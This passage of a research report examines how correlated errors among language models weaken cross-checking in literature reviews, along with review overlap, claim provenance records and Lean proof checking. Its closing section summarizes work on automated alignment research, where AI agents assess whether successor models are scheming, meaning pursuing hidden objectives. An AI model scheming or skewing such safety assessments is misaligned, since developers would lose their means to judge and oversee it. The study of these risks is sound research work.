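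Checkers also miss errors that they share with the writer. One of the three syntheses described the Spanish plume as a warm, moist layer. Several of the 102 articles describe it that way too, so a checker who opened one of them would have found support for the claim. But in the 1968 paper that first described the mechanism, warm, dry air lies above a moist layer. The synthesis had repeated a mistake from the literature, and it took someone who knew the original definition to notice.

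The spot-check formula hides this problem because its *s* is an average. Suppose a checker recognizes every error of one kind and none of another, and the two kinds are equally common. Then *s* is 0.5, but doubling the sample to compensate will find more errors of the first kind and still none of the second, so the 3/*n* bound covers only errors the checker can recognize. When a language model checks another model's review, the errors it can't recognize may be the same ones the writing model made.

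## When agreeing models and reviews share the same errors

A second model can catch the first one's errors only if it doesn't share them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used three sets of answers to measure how often different models make the same mistakes. Two sets came from public leaderboards that score models on multiple-choice questions, with 349 models answering 12,032 questions on Hugging Face's leaderboard and 71 models answering 14,042 on Stanford's Helm. For the third, they had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand for comparison.

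Overall agreement is a poor measure of shared error. Two models that are each right 90% of the time must both be right on at least 80% of the questions, so they will agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. Questions on the Helm leaderboard have three wrong options, so random choices would match a third of the time, but the average was 60%. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% expected by chance. Almost every pair of models exceeded chance on both leaderboards.

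For the résumés, each model's error was the difference between its rating and the human rating. These errors had a correlation of about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies. Some of that correlation may come from the human ratings, because an unusual human rating shifts every model's error in the same direction.

### Why good models make the same mistakes

More accurate models shared more of their errors. In Kim and colleagues' regression, when two Helm models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer about 74% of the time if each is one standard deviation more accurate than average, compared with 60% if both are average. Having the same developer adds only about 2 percentage points on Helm but about 7 on Hugging Face, where sharing a base architecture adds another 8 and accuracy matters less.

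Models from the same developer are more likely to share errors, since companies reuse training data and methods and often build one model on another. When two Llama models, one apparently derived from the other, were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. But the figure was 99.87% for Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, and Kim and colleagues know of no announced connection between those two models.

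Nobody has established why accuracy has this effect. One possible reason is that developers train their models on much of the same web text and fine-tune them in similar ways. Another is that better models get the easy questions right, and the questions they still miss tend to have a tempting wrong option. Errors in the answer key would also make good models appear to share mistakes, because they would all be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers as equally wrong, although some are closer to the truth.

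Shared errors lead a checking model to overrate the work it checks. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading the others, models less accurate than that one scored too high, because a wrong answer was marked right whenever the key contained the same mistake. Scores were especially inflated for models from the same developer.

### The effective number

Correlation can be converted into an effective number, which is how many independent sources would carry as much information as a given set of correlated ones. Suppose *n* estimates have errors with the same variance *σ*², and the average correlation between any two errors is *r*. The variance of their average is

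(*σ*²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

An average of *k* independent estimates has variance *σ*²/*k*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number:

*k* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The *n* estimates count as *n* independent estimates when *r* is 0 and as only one when *r* is 1. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, so when *r* is 0.5, even a thousand models count as fewer than two independent ones.

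For *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate probabilities for 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.771, so the three models count as

3 / (1 + 2 × 0.771) ≈ 1.18

Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, which would make three people worth between 1.9 and 2.5 independent forecasters. The true gap between people and models is probably smaller, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so all sensible forecasters err in the same direction when an event is a real surprise. A fair comparison would need the errors of individual people on the same 568 questions. The models are also old.

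Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, found a correlation of 0.530 in groups of eight, which gives

8 / (1 + 7 × 0.530) ≈ 1.70

The eight answers came from one small model responding to the same mathematics question, not from eight models, and the errors were made by the software that graded them. That software handles some forms of answer badly, such as square roots, so if it misgrades one answer in a group, it will often misgrade the others. Some questions may also be harder to grade than others, and Xin did not separate the two effects. The figure is still a useful warning for anyone who runs one automatic checker over a whole review. The false alarms in İlter's first citation audit came largely from a few software faults that recurred across papers.

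Recent models from competing companies also make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses in 400 cases. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Across six leading models, the correlation hardly changed after Hossain and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of each case, as measured with smaller models.

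A higher effective number does not guarantee better answers, because weak models add variety partly by making mistakes that strong ones don't. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to the six leading ones, the effective number rose from 1.88 to 3.83 and the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. The GPT, Claude and Grok models alone reached 93.3% with an effective number of only 1.41.

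### When every model agrees

People naturally trust unanimous answers most. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it. The nine models were equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges. They agreed unanimously on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas Kohli estimates that nine independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Many of the sentences are ambiguous, so some of these errors may be defensible readings.

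Systematic review teams use agreement between models to decide what people need to look at. For *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of research on student feedback, models from DeepSeek and Mistral screened each abstract separately, and people then examined the disagreements. The team cautions that agreement between the models shows consistency and is not independent evidence of accuracy. With this design, people may never see a relevant study that both models reject.

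As the previous section showed, two independent screeners who each miss 13% of relevant studies would both miss only 1.7%. If their errors have correlation *r*, the share that both miss is

0.13² + *r* × 0.13 × 0.87

At *r* = 0.5 that is 7.3%, more than four times as many. The second screener still catches nearly half of what the first one misses, but far less than a team would expect if it assumed the screeners' errors were independent. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) reports that the models agreed strongly with each other (0.864 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) but often disagreed with the correct decisions, which limits what combining them can achieve. Keeping any paper that either model selects finds more relevant studies but also lets in more irrelevant ones.

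### Asking one model many times

Because its word choices are partly random, a model can answer the same question differently each time. A common remedy is to ask repeatedly and take the most frequent answer. This works well against random slips. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) gives the standard result: if each of *K* independent runs is wrong with probability at most *δ*, and *δ* is below one half, the majority is wrong with probability at most

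exp(−2*K*(½ − *δ*)²)

which shrinks quickly as *K* grows. For a yes-or-no question that a model gets wrong 30% of the time, the exact figure for a majority of 15 runs is only 5%. But if the model gets the question wrong 70% of the time, the majority will be wrong 95% of the time. Repetition makes a model more consistent, whether or not the answer it favors is right.

How much this helps therefore depends on how much of the error is random. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured this in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, using 15 open models and 529 questions that call for a rough estimate of some quantity. They divided each model's error into a part that all its answers to a question have in common, with variance *A*, and a random part with variance *B*. Averaging *N* answers leaves

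*A* + *B*/*N*

so no amount of repetition reduces *A*. For the typical model, *A* was about 91% of the total, and averaging 30 answers reduced the error by only 1.7%. The models were fairly small and ran with their reasoning modes turned off, so the split may be different for leading models. According to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), reasoning makes models wrong less often, but their remaining errors fall more often on the same wrong answer.

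Letting copies of a model discuss the question did not help much either. After three rounds of discussion, the spread of answers within Fortuna and Bertalanič's teams had fallen by 93%, but the shared error was essentially unchanged. The near-perfect agreement among the final answers was therefore very little evidence that they were correct.

Voting can make results worse. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) reports that one model's score for checking altered mathematical solutions fell from 76% to 32% with majority voting. If these are simple accuracy figures, something besides voting must also have changed, perhaps the sampling settings. A model that is right 76% of the time on average must favor the right answer on at least half the questions, so voting alone should not lower its score to 32%.

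### Asking many models once

Using different models should help more, because they differ in more than their random choices, but they can still make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions to answer from memory. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

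The majority vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, whose average score was about 75%. Fifteen independent models with that average would have reached roughly 98% by voting, so shared errors explain the shortfall better than weak models do, although a few questions relied on documents the models had not received. A team can pick the best model only if it has questions with known answers to test the models on.

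Manrique and colleagues also stress that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the group collectively "knows" the answer. That figure is no evidence of knowledge, because fifteen models guessing at random among four options would include at least one correct guess on 98.7% of questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵).

Other tests are more favorable to combining models:

- In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, 21 combinations of model and prompt counted as only about 2.6 but did better together than any one of them alone.
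- For *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) collected forecasts from 15 models on 254 questions. A formula that learned how to weight the models from 160 of the questions beat every individual model on the other 94.
- On a genetics exam described in *Benchmarking the performance of large language models on medical genetics questions*, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 tended to miss different questions, but they made only nine and eight errors respectively.

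It is less clear whether the models need to come from different developers. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Kohli found a much smaller difference (0.44 versus 0.39), and Hossain and colleagues found almost none among leading models. A team that wants independent opinions should measure the correlation on its own material, using claims that people have already checked. Douven's method also needs known answers.

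*Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* describes a data extraction test using GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Where the two models agreed, they were right 94% of the time, compared with about 80% for single models, and invented values fell from around 2.5% to 0.25%. Agreement improved accuracy, but by less than it should have if the models' errors were independent. If each model is right 80% of the time and they err independently, both are right on 64% of items and both wrong on 4%. Even if they gave the same wrong value every time both were wrong, their agreed answers would be right 94% of the time (64/68). Independent mistakes in a number rarely match, so the accuracy of agreed answers should have been higher than 94%.

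Human judgments are correlated too. Kohli estimates that ten people's answers to the sentence questions count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent answers, roughly twice the figure for the nine models. The ten answers are drawn at random from everyone's pooled responses, so the estimate reflects only the correlation that arises because some questions are harder than others. Answers from ten people who trained in the same department would probably count as fewer independent answers. Even so, adding a human reader to a panel of models is likely to add more information than adding another model.

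### What voting can't remove

Voting removes errors that differ from one voter to the next. If one run misreads a table and four read it correctly, the majority will be right. But voting can't remove an error that most of the voters make, whether because they learned the same falsehood in training or because the mistake is easy to make. In Thelwall's test, a majority vote of three models recognized fewer retracted papers than the best model alone. Even when two models match on a detail as specific as an expert's name, both may have invented it, as with Elena Vasquez.

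Some shared errors come entirely from the material the models receive. Five completely independent readers given only the articles that misdescribe the Spanish plume would all repeat the mistake, and better or more varied models would not help. Voting also can't reveal a paper that the search missed.

### Reviews that rest on the same studies

Similarly, systematic reviews can agree because they include the same studies. This is a particular problem for overviews (also called umbrella reviews), which summarize systematic reviews. In *Managing overlap of primary study results across systematic reviews*, Lunny, Pieper and colleagues (2021) explain that an analysis that uses one study's result several times overstates the number of participants and makes the result look too precise. A standard error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so counting a result four times makes it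 look twice as precise as it is.

The usual measure of overlap is the corrected covered area, which Pieper and colleagues proposed in 2014. *Effectiveness of lasers in managing dentine hypersensitivity* shows how to calculate it. The researchers draw up a table with one row per primary study and one column per review, and mark each study that a review includes. Let *N* be the number of marks, *r* the number of distinct studies and *c* the number of reviews. (Here *r* has nothing to do with correlation.) The corrected covered area is

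(*N* − *r*) / (*rc* − *r*)

Every study must appear in at least one review, so the formula subtracts *r* marks from both the top and the bottom. The result is the number of repeat appearances as a share of the largest number possible. It is 0% if no two reviews share a study and 100% if every review includes every study.

Suppose three reviews cover 20 distinct studies and include them 36 times in total. The corrected covered area is

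(36 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 16/40 = 40%

By the usual scale, up to 5% is slight overlap, 6–10% moderate, 11–15% high and anything above 15% very high. Methodologists would therefore call 40% very high and would not treat the three reviews as three separate confirmations. But the figure doesn't show which reviews overlap. Two very different arrangements produce it:

| | All three reviews overlap | Two reviews are identical |
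|---|---|---|
| Studies in all three reviews | 8 | 0 |
| Studies in exactly two reviews | 0 | 16 |
| Studies in only one review | 12 (four per review) | 4 (all in the third review) |
| Total inclusions | 36 | 36 |
| Corrected covered area | 40% | 40% |

In the second arrangement, the third review shares nothing with the others. If it reaches the same conclusion, it provides separate support, although from only four studies. The two identical reviews add nothing to each other's evidence.

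In the first arrangement, each review contains 12 studies, eight of which appear in all three reviews. If all the studies are equally informative and each review averages its studies, the correlation between any two reviews' results is 8/12. The effective number of reviews is then 3/(1 + 2 × 8/12), or about 1.3. Averaging the 20 studies, counting each one once, would be equivalent to 20/12, or about 1.7 reviews. Combining the reviews' conclusions therefore wastes information as well as creating false confidence.

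In real overviews, the average overlap can be modest even when two reviews include nearly the same studies. *Operative Versus Non-Operative Management for Pancreatic Trauma* covers six reviews with 95 distinct studies and 137 inclusions, so the overlap is 42/475, or 8.8%. That counts as moderate, yet 16 of the 17 studies in one review also appear in another. Methodologists therefore recommend also calculating the overlap for each pair of reviews, which is the number of shared studies divided by the number of distinct ones.

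The scale is only a rough guide. Bracchiglione, Meza and colleagues (2025) point out in *Impact of matrix-construction assumptions on quantitative overlap assessment in overviews* that the scale's cut-offs are arbitrary and that nobody has tested how much bias a given overlap causes. They recalculated the measure for seven overviews, building each table in 16 ways. For one overview, the result ranged from 5.2% (moderate) to 18.7% (very high), depending on choices such as whether to count studies that had no data on the main outcome. The measure also gives a trial of 50 patients the same weight as one of 5,000, so it can be low even when a single large trial decides the result in every review.

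Overlap between reviews can be useful. When two teams analyze the same trials with different methods and reach the same conclusion, their agreement is evidence that the conclusion doesn't depend on one team's choices. But it can't reveal a flaw in the trials. If one of the trials is fraudulent, both reviews will include it. Likewise, if ten safety papers share an untested assumption, their agreement can be a check on their analysis but not on the assumption.

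Researchers writing an overview can deal with overlap by keeping only the best or most recent review, by reanalyzing the primary studies, or by including every review and reporting how much they share. But of the 193 overviews of health treatments that Bracchiglione and colleagues examined, 44% never mentioned overlap and another 7% raised it only in the discussion. The labor involved may be one reason. Most journals print a review's included studies in the same list as its other references, and Bracchiglione and colleagues know of no machine-readable record that separates them. Building the full set of tables for one overview took them more than a week of full-time work.

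## Tracing each claim to its evidence

Clark, Ciccarese and Goble (2014) write in *Micropublications* that Greenberg analyzed citations in "over 300 publications" on one muscle disease, and give two references for the sentence. Greenberg's beta amyloid network contained 242 papers. The larger number may come from the second reference or may be a mistake, and readers can find out only by searching both works for the number.

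A reference list shows which works an author cites, but not which claim each work supports, which passage supports it, or whether the author read that passage or only someone else's summary. Readers have to trace each claim to its evidence themselves.

### Three ways to record a claim

Shotton (2010), in *CiTO, the Citation Typing Ontology*, proposed a fixed vocabulary of 23 relationships that lets software read why one work cites another. Some are factual, like "uses data from" and "uses method in", and others are rhetorical, like "confirms", "qualifies" and "refutes". One citation can have several labels. Greenberg had to sort 675 citations by reading them. Shotton uses that study to argue that machine-readable citations would make citation networks like Greenberg's easy to build.

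The labels record what the citing author meant, though, and the author can be wrong. Three papers cited a mostly negative beta amyloid study as confirmation, and their authors would presumably have labeled those citations "confirms". CiTO also connects whole documents, so it can't show which of a paper's fifty claims a source supports.

A nanopublication records a single claim as one statement in a formal language, along with the article or database it came from and some terms for filtering, such as the species. A micropublication, the format Clark and colleagues propose, keeps the claim in ordinary language and can link it to its evidence. Their example comes from a study which found that rapamycin, a drug that inhibits the protein mTOR, can slow or block a version of Alzheimer's disease in mice. The table shows what each format would record.

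| Format | Record of the rapamycin claim |
|---|---|
| CiTO | A later paper "obtains support from" the mouse study |
| Nanopublication | The claim in database codes (P42345 stands for mTOR), the article it came from, and terms for filtering |
| Micropublication, shortest form | The claim as a sentence, and who made it |
| Micropublication, full form | The same sentence, linked to the data and methods behind it, the other claims it relies on, and any challenges to it |

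Nanopublications have a part called "Support", but it holds the filtering terms, not the evidence. A settled fact may not need its evidence attached. Clark and colleagues discuss "mosquitos transmit malaria", which nobody now disputes. In the late nineteenth century it was an open question, and stating it without evidence would have given scientists no reason to believe it. Literature reviews mostly deal with claims that are still unsettled.

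By 2014, researchers were using nanopublications to combine chemical and biological databases, including Open PHACTS, a collection of drug data. The nanopublication guidelines did not suggest using the format for ordinary articles. An earlier format, the structured digital abstract, had already faltered. According to Clark and colleagues, authors had little incentive to formalize their claims, and the few who wanted to had poor software. Scientific claims also often contain hedges, which are awkward to express in code. Micropublications avoid that problem by making the code optional, but someone still has to fill them in.

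Neither CiTO nor micropublications seem to have become routine in journals, since Puy and colleagues still had to read the documents to classify their irrigation citations in 2025. AI research assistants could make these links easier to record. An assistant that has just extracted a finding has already located the passage, so saving the link takes almost no extra work, whereas an author would have to go back and find it.

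### Checking whether a source supports a claim

Citation checkers can test whether a work exists, whether the reference describes it correctly, and whether it supports the claim. The fact that a work exists is weak evidence that it supports the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested AI research agents on unsolved biomedical questions. Almost all the works they cited existed, but 15.9% of the real ones did not support the claim. That is about twice the rate of major citation errors another study found in medical papers, although the two studies may have used different thresholds for an error. A real paper cited for the wrong claim is more dangerous than an obvious fake, because the link works and the reader is more likely to trust it.

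*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a system built for the first two tests. The system looks for each reference on the web and in scholarly databases, and compares its title, authors, venue and identifier with what it finds. Despite the paper's subtitle, "You Cited It, But Did You Read It?", the system doesn't check whether the source supports the claim.

On references from real papers, the system caught 95.1% of the 467 faulty ones and wrongly flagged 5.2% of the 2,889 sound ones. About 75% of its flags were correct, but 14% of the references in this test were faulty, far more than in most journals. If only 0.27% were faulty, as Zhao and colleagues estimate for nonexistent references in PubMed Central, about 5% of its flags would be correct. The true share of correct flags would be higher, because the system also flags real works cited with the wrong authors or venue, and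 those errors are more common than nonexistent references.

The results for general-purpose models are harder to trust. The Decoder's report that GPT-5.2 flagged nearly half of legitimate citations is based on this same test, where the model flagged 1,379 of the 2,889. On the paper's other test set, which used faults introduced by the researchers, GPT-5.2 flagged none of 3,586 sound references. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 94% of the sound references in that set but only 26% in the real papers. Shi and colleagues describe the models' behavior as consistent across the two sets, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. They also found that the models didn't reliably search when told to, which may explain some of the differences between the sets.

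Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) addressed the third test in *BibAgent*. They assembled 6,350 examples of miscitation from 254 fields and report that their system checked citations more accurately than leading language models did. When the cited work is behind a paywall, the system infers whether the citation is valid from how later papers cite that work.

Checking a citation against other documents that cite the same source is a risky substitute for reading the source. At least six documents cite a United Nations report for the 40% irrigation figure, which the report doesn't contain. A checker that relied on those documents would find that they agree and approve a seventh with the same error. It would be safer to mark a citation as unchecked when the checker hasn't read the source. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) criticizes existing detectors for having no category for unresolved evidence,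 and İlter's first audit shows what can happen without one.

Reading every source is expensive, so some checkers read selectively. The system in *Detecting Miscitation on the Scholarly Web through LLM-Augmented Text-Rich Graph Learning* (2026) first assesses citations from their text and their place in the citation network. In each round, a language model then examines the 20% whose first assessments were least certain. A citation whose text and place in the network both look normal may therefore never get a closer reading.

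### What research agents record

Some AI research agents now get their references from a database instead of writing them from memory. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a system that runs experiments and writes papers about them. One of its agents plans six to ten literature searches. Ordinary code then runs them on Semantic Scholar, ranks up to 25 results per search by citation count, and copies the reference details from the database until it has 8 to 15 works.

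This should prevent most invented references, but ranking by citation count builds in the bias that Greenberg found. If the other databases fail, the system uses Google Scholar, which sometimes lists papers that don't exist. The system also collects its references before it drafts the text, so it can still cite a real paper for a claim the paper doesn't support.

Copying reference details from a database is sensible even when a model can search the web. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) tested three leading models with web search on 931 papers, and only 50.9% of the reference entries they wrote were correct in every field. A tool that retrieved the details and let the model revise its entry raised the share to 78.3%. According to *MuninAI* (2026), models got the DOI wrong more often than any other field, which matters because software relies on the DOI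 to find the work.

When several agents share a task, it also helps to know which one made a mistake. If one searches, another summarizes and a third writes, an unsupported sentence in the final report could have started with any of them. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) proposes sampling sentences from every agent's output, discarding those that need no citation, and checking the rest. A test on three open-source systems and 20 research questions produced roughly 200 sentences per agent. If 20 of 200 were wrong, the true error rate could be from about 7% to 15%, and sentences from the same question probably share errors, which widens the range. But even a rough figure would show a developer whether to work on the search or the writing.

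### Three reports and one study

This invented example uses the study of 84 nurses from the section on repeated summarizing. An AI research assistant is writing a report on naps for hospital staff. It finds three earlier reports that say naps reduce medication errors, and a separate study of alertness. Each row of the table is one claim.

| | Claim | Where it appears | Rests directly on |
|---|---|---|---|
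| A | Naps reduced medication errors in nurses short of sleep | Study of 84 nurses | Its own data |
| B | Naps made ambulance drivers more alert at night | Study of 50 drivers | Its own data |
| C | Naps reduce medication errors | Hospital report | A |
| D | Naps reduce medication errors | Union briefing | C |
| E | Naps reduce medication errors | AI-written review | C and D |
| F | Naps make night staff more alert | AI-written review | B |
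| G | A nap program would prevent 40 medication errors a year | New report | C, D and E |
| H | Hospitals should offer naps before night shifts | New report | F and G |

A reader can count independent origins by following the last column back to a study's own data. C leads to A. D leads to C and then to A, and E leads to A by both of its routes. Three reports make the claim about medication errors, but it has one origin. H has two origins, the study of nurses and the study of drivers, but only one of them measured medication errors.

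This count is a maximum because two studies can share patients or data, as two of Greenberg's four supportive papers probably did. Correlated errors would reduce the effective number further.

Now suppose the journal retracts the study of nurses. The assistant, or whoever maintains the records, has to work forward through the table:

1. C has lost its only evidence, so the hospital should withdraw it or find another source.
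2. D and E have lost theirs too, although neither document cites the study.
3. G has to go, because the figure of 40 came from the size of the effect in A.
4. H now rests only on F. Hospitals might still want alert staff, but somebody has to decide whether that is enough for the recommendation.

B and F don't change. An alert that matched reference lists against a database of retractions would reach only the hospital, since the other documents don't cite the study directly. Following citations from document to document would reach all of them, but it would also cast doubt on everything in the AI-written review, including F. With a record for each claim, the assistant can identify the affected claims without discarding sound results. Few reviews are corrected after a retraction, perhaps partly because nobody can easily list the claims affected.

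### The fields a record needs

The earlier cases suggest what each record should contain. Here is how the hospital's record for claim C might look:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Naps reduce medication errors |
| Source and version | Study of 84 nurses, published version; no retraction found on December 1, 2026 |
| Passage | Results section, fourth paragraph, with the exact sentence |
| Relationship | Supports in part: the study found a benefit only after less than six hours' sleep |
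| What the writer read | The full paper |
| Model and prompt | Name and version of the model, its settings, and the full instructions |
| Author | AI draft, edited by a person |
| Checks | Software found the sentence in the paper. One person compared it with the claim and recommended adding the condition about sleep. |

The version matters because papers change. İlter's preprint reversed its main finding, so a citation to "İlter" is ambiguous unless it gives the version. CiTO can distinguish versions because it treats a draft, a preprint and a published article as different expressions of the same work. The retraction check needs a date because a paper can be retracted after the review comes out.

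If the record includes the exact passage, software can check that the words are in the source, and a person has to read only one paragraph to judge whether they support the claim. Recording what the writer read would expose the indirect citations that Baethge and Jergas found in medical papers. If the hospital's writer had read only a summary, the record should name the summary too, because the condition about sleep may have been lost there.

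If a team records which model and prompt produced each claim, it can find every claim that came from a faulty setup. Peters and Chin-Yee found that asking for accuracy made models overgeneralize more often, so a team that had used that instruction would want to recheck those summaries first. Recording the model also helps the team judge whether a second check is independent, since a check by a closely related model adds little. Checkers should be able to mark a claim "unresolved" as well as "supported" or "unsupported", and they should record what they compared it with, because a claim can match an earlier summary and still misstate the study.

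Software should fill in as much of the record as possible while the assistant works, because a model that reconstructs its sources afterward can invent a passage or a check as easily as a reference.

### Mathematics, where software can check the argument

In most sciences a record can only lead a reader to the evidence, but in mathematics the argument is the evidence, and software can check all of it. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions and proofs in enough detail for a computer to verify every step. Its core, called the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so readers don't have to trust that the author was careful or honest. By contrast, a reader of a clinical trial has to trust that the patients existed and that the researchers recorded their results honestly.

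Checking matters more when an argument is long. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes a Tsinghua University project that used AI to check part of a huge theorem. For one result, the project built a network of 30,298 statements with 186,187 recorded dependencies, and the longest chain had 458 layers. If each layer had a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole chain would be right only 1% of the time. A literature review built on such a chain would almost certainly contain an error, but a proof of that length can be reliable if Lean checks every layer.

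The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles, totaling roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff and dozens of AI agents translated the whole proof into Lean in 24 days.

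The formalization exposed many errors in the articles. Most were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing hypotheses, which are the mathematical equivalent of dropped qualifications. But 34 departures from the published arguments were more noteworthy. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report finding a problem in a published argument and proving the result another way. The classification turned out to be true, so this human-written literature had reached the right conclusion despite its errors. Medical reviews often do too, but their readers have no comparable way to confirm it.

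On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts, about 45% of them with some Lean code. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts that had no Lean code because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Lean would have rejected the faulty step. OpenAI could also trace the error's effects quickly because, unlike the journals and authors in Kataoka and colleagues' study, it had a record of which manuscripts depended on which.

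### What the formal statement means

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the code. It can't check that this statement means the same as the one in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, illustrates the problem with Fermat's Last Theorem. Someone might write in Lean that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3,

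*a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ

This statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Any attempt to prove it would fail, and somebody would notice. An error that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the author excluded zero but accidentally limited *n* to multiples of 4, the statement would be true and Lean would accept a proof of it, even though that case is much easier than the full theorem and Fermat himself could prove it.

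Sometimes the code covers less than the paper. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily assume the main result was checked.

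A more recent case is OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, in six papers dated December 4, 2026. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also state that there are infinitely many counterexamples, a separate claim that needs its own entry in any record.

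A mathematician who knows Lean can usually compare a formal statement with the prose easily, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The statement of the classification depends on about 5,600, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. The working proof is by far the strongest evidence that those definitions are right. If a definition left out one of the groups, the classification would be false and nobody could prove it. The proof is weaker evidence that no definition is too broad, because adding groups to the list makes it easier to prove that the list is complete.

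Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large-scale effort to put mathematics into Lean, but expect a badly done one to cause "lasting damage". For example, a wrong definition in a shared library could change the meaning of every theorem that uses it, even if Lean has checked all the proofs.

Software can give literature reviews some of this protection. It can repeat the arithmetic of a meta-analysis and confirm that a quotation is in its source, but it can't confirm that a trial took place.

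### Where a good record doesn't help

A complete record can still lead to a false study. If the Cureus paper had recorded the version and passage behind its sentence about bixonimania, every entry could have been correct, because the fake trial did describe the disease. The record would have made the mistake easier to find, since a checker would have opened a paper about "made-up individuals", but someone would still have had to read that paper, and a more skillful fraud would have gone undetected even then.

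Authors also often fail to disclose AI use, as Saad and Ting found in astronomy, though they sometimes leave chatbot text in their papers. Popular Science's *AI-generated nonsense is leaking into scientific journals* describes a Google Scholar search that found 115 articles with the chatbot phrase "As of my last knowledge update". This kind of search misses authors who read their papers and remove such phrases.

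Others deny using AI. In August 2026 Retraction Watch mentioned a "never AI" research company that had offered it a guest post about retracted trials and turned out to be entirely AI. This may be the same company that Maiberg describes, with Elena Vasquez as its founder, in which case the two reports are one example. For any document that an assistant finds on the web, "human" in the author field therefore relies only on the publisher's claim, and "unknown" is often more accurate.

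## Automated alignment research and its safety assessments

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and to detect when they don't. They test models for behavior such as deception, look for warning signs in the models' internal workings, and develop training methods to correct the problems they find.

AI agents now do some alignment research. A developer can combine their results with human research into an overall safety assessment, a judgement of how likely an AI system is to be safe. The assessment resembles a literature review, except that the developer may rely on it to decide whether to deploy the system.

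### How sound-looking research could mislead

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that safety assessments from automated alignment research could be badly wrong even if no AI agent tries to sabotage them. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

In one plan for automated alignment research, each generation of AI helps to assess the next. Agent N and human researchers study Agent N+1 and estimate the probability that it isn't scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden objective. If the probability is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2, so each assessment builds on the previous one.

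Bowkis and colleagues worry about research tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a more capable one. Asking more people doesn't help if they all err in the same direction. Other tasks are easier to assess. Proving a theorem has clear criteria for success, and people can judge well whether a photograph contains a bus even without such criteria.

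Alignment research depends heavily on such judgements because nobody can measure its real target directly. A developer can't safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm just to see what it does. Researchers have to use indirect measures, such as the model's score on an honesty test, and then judge what the results imply.

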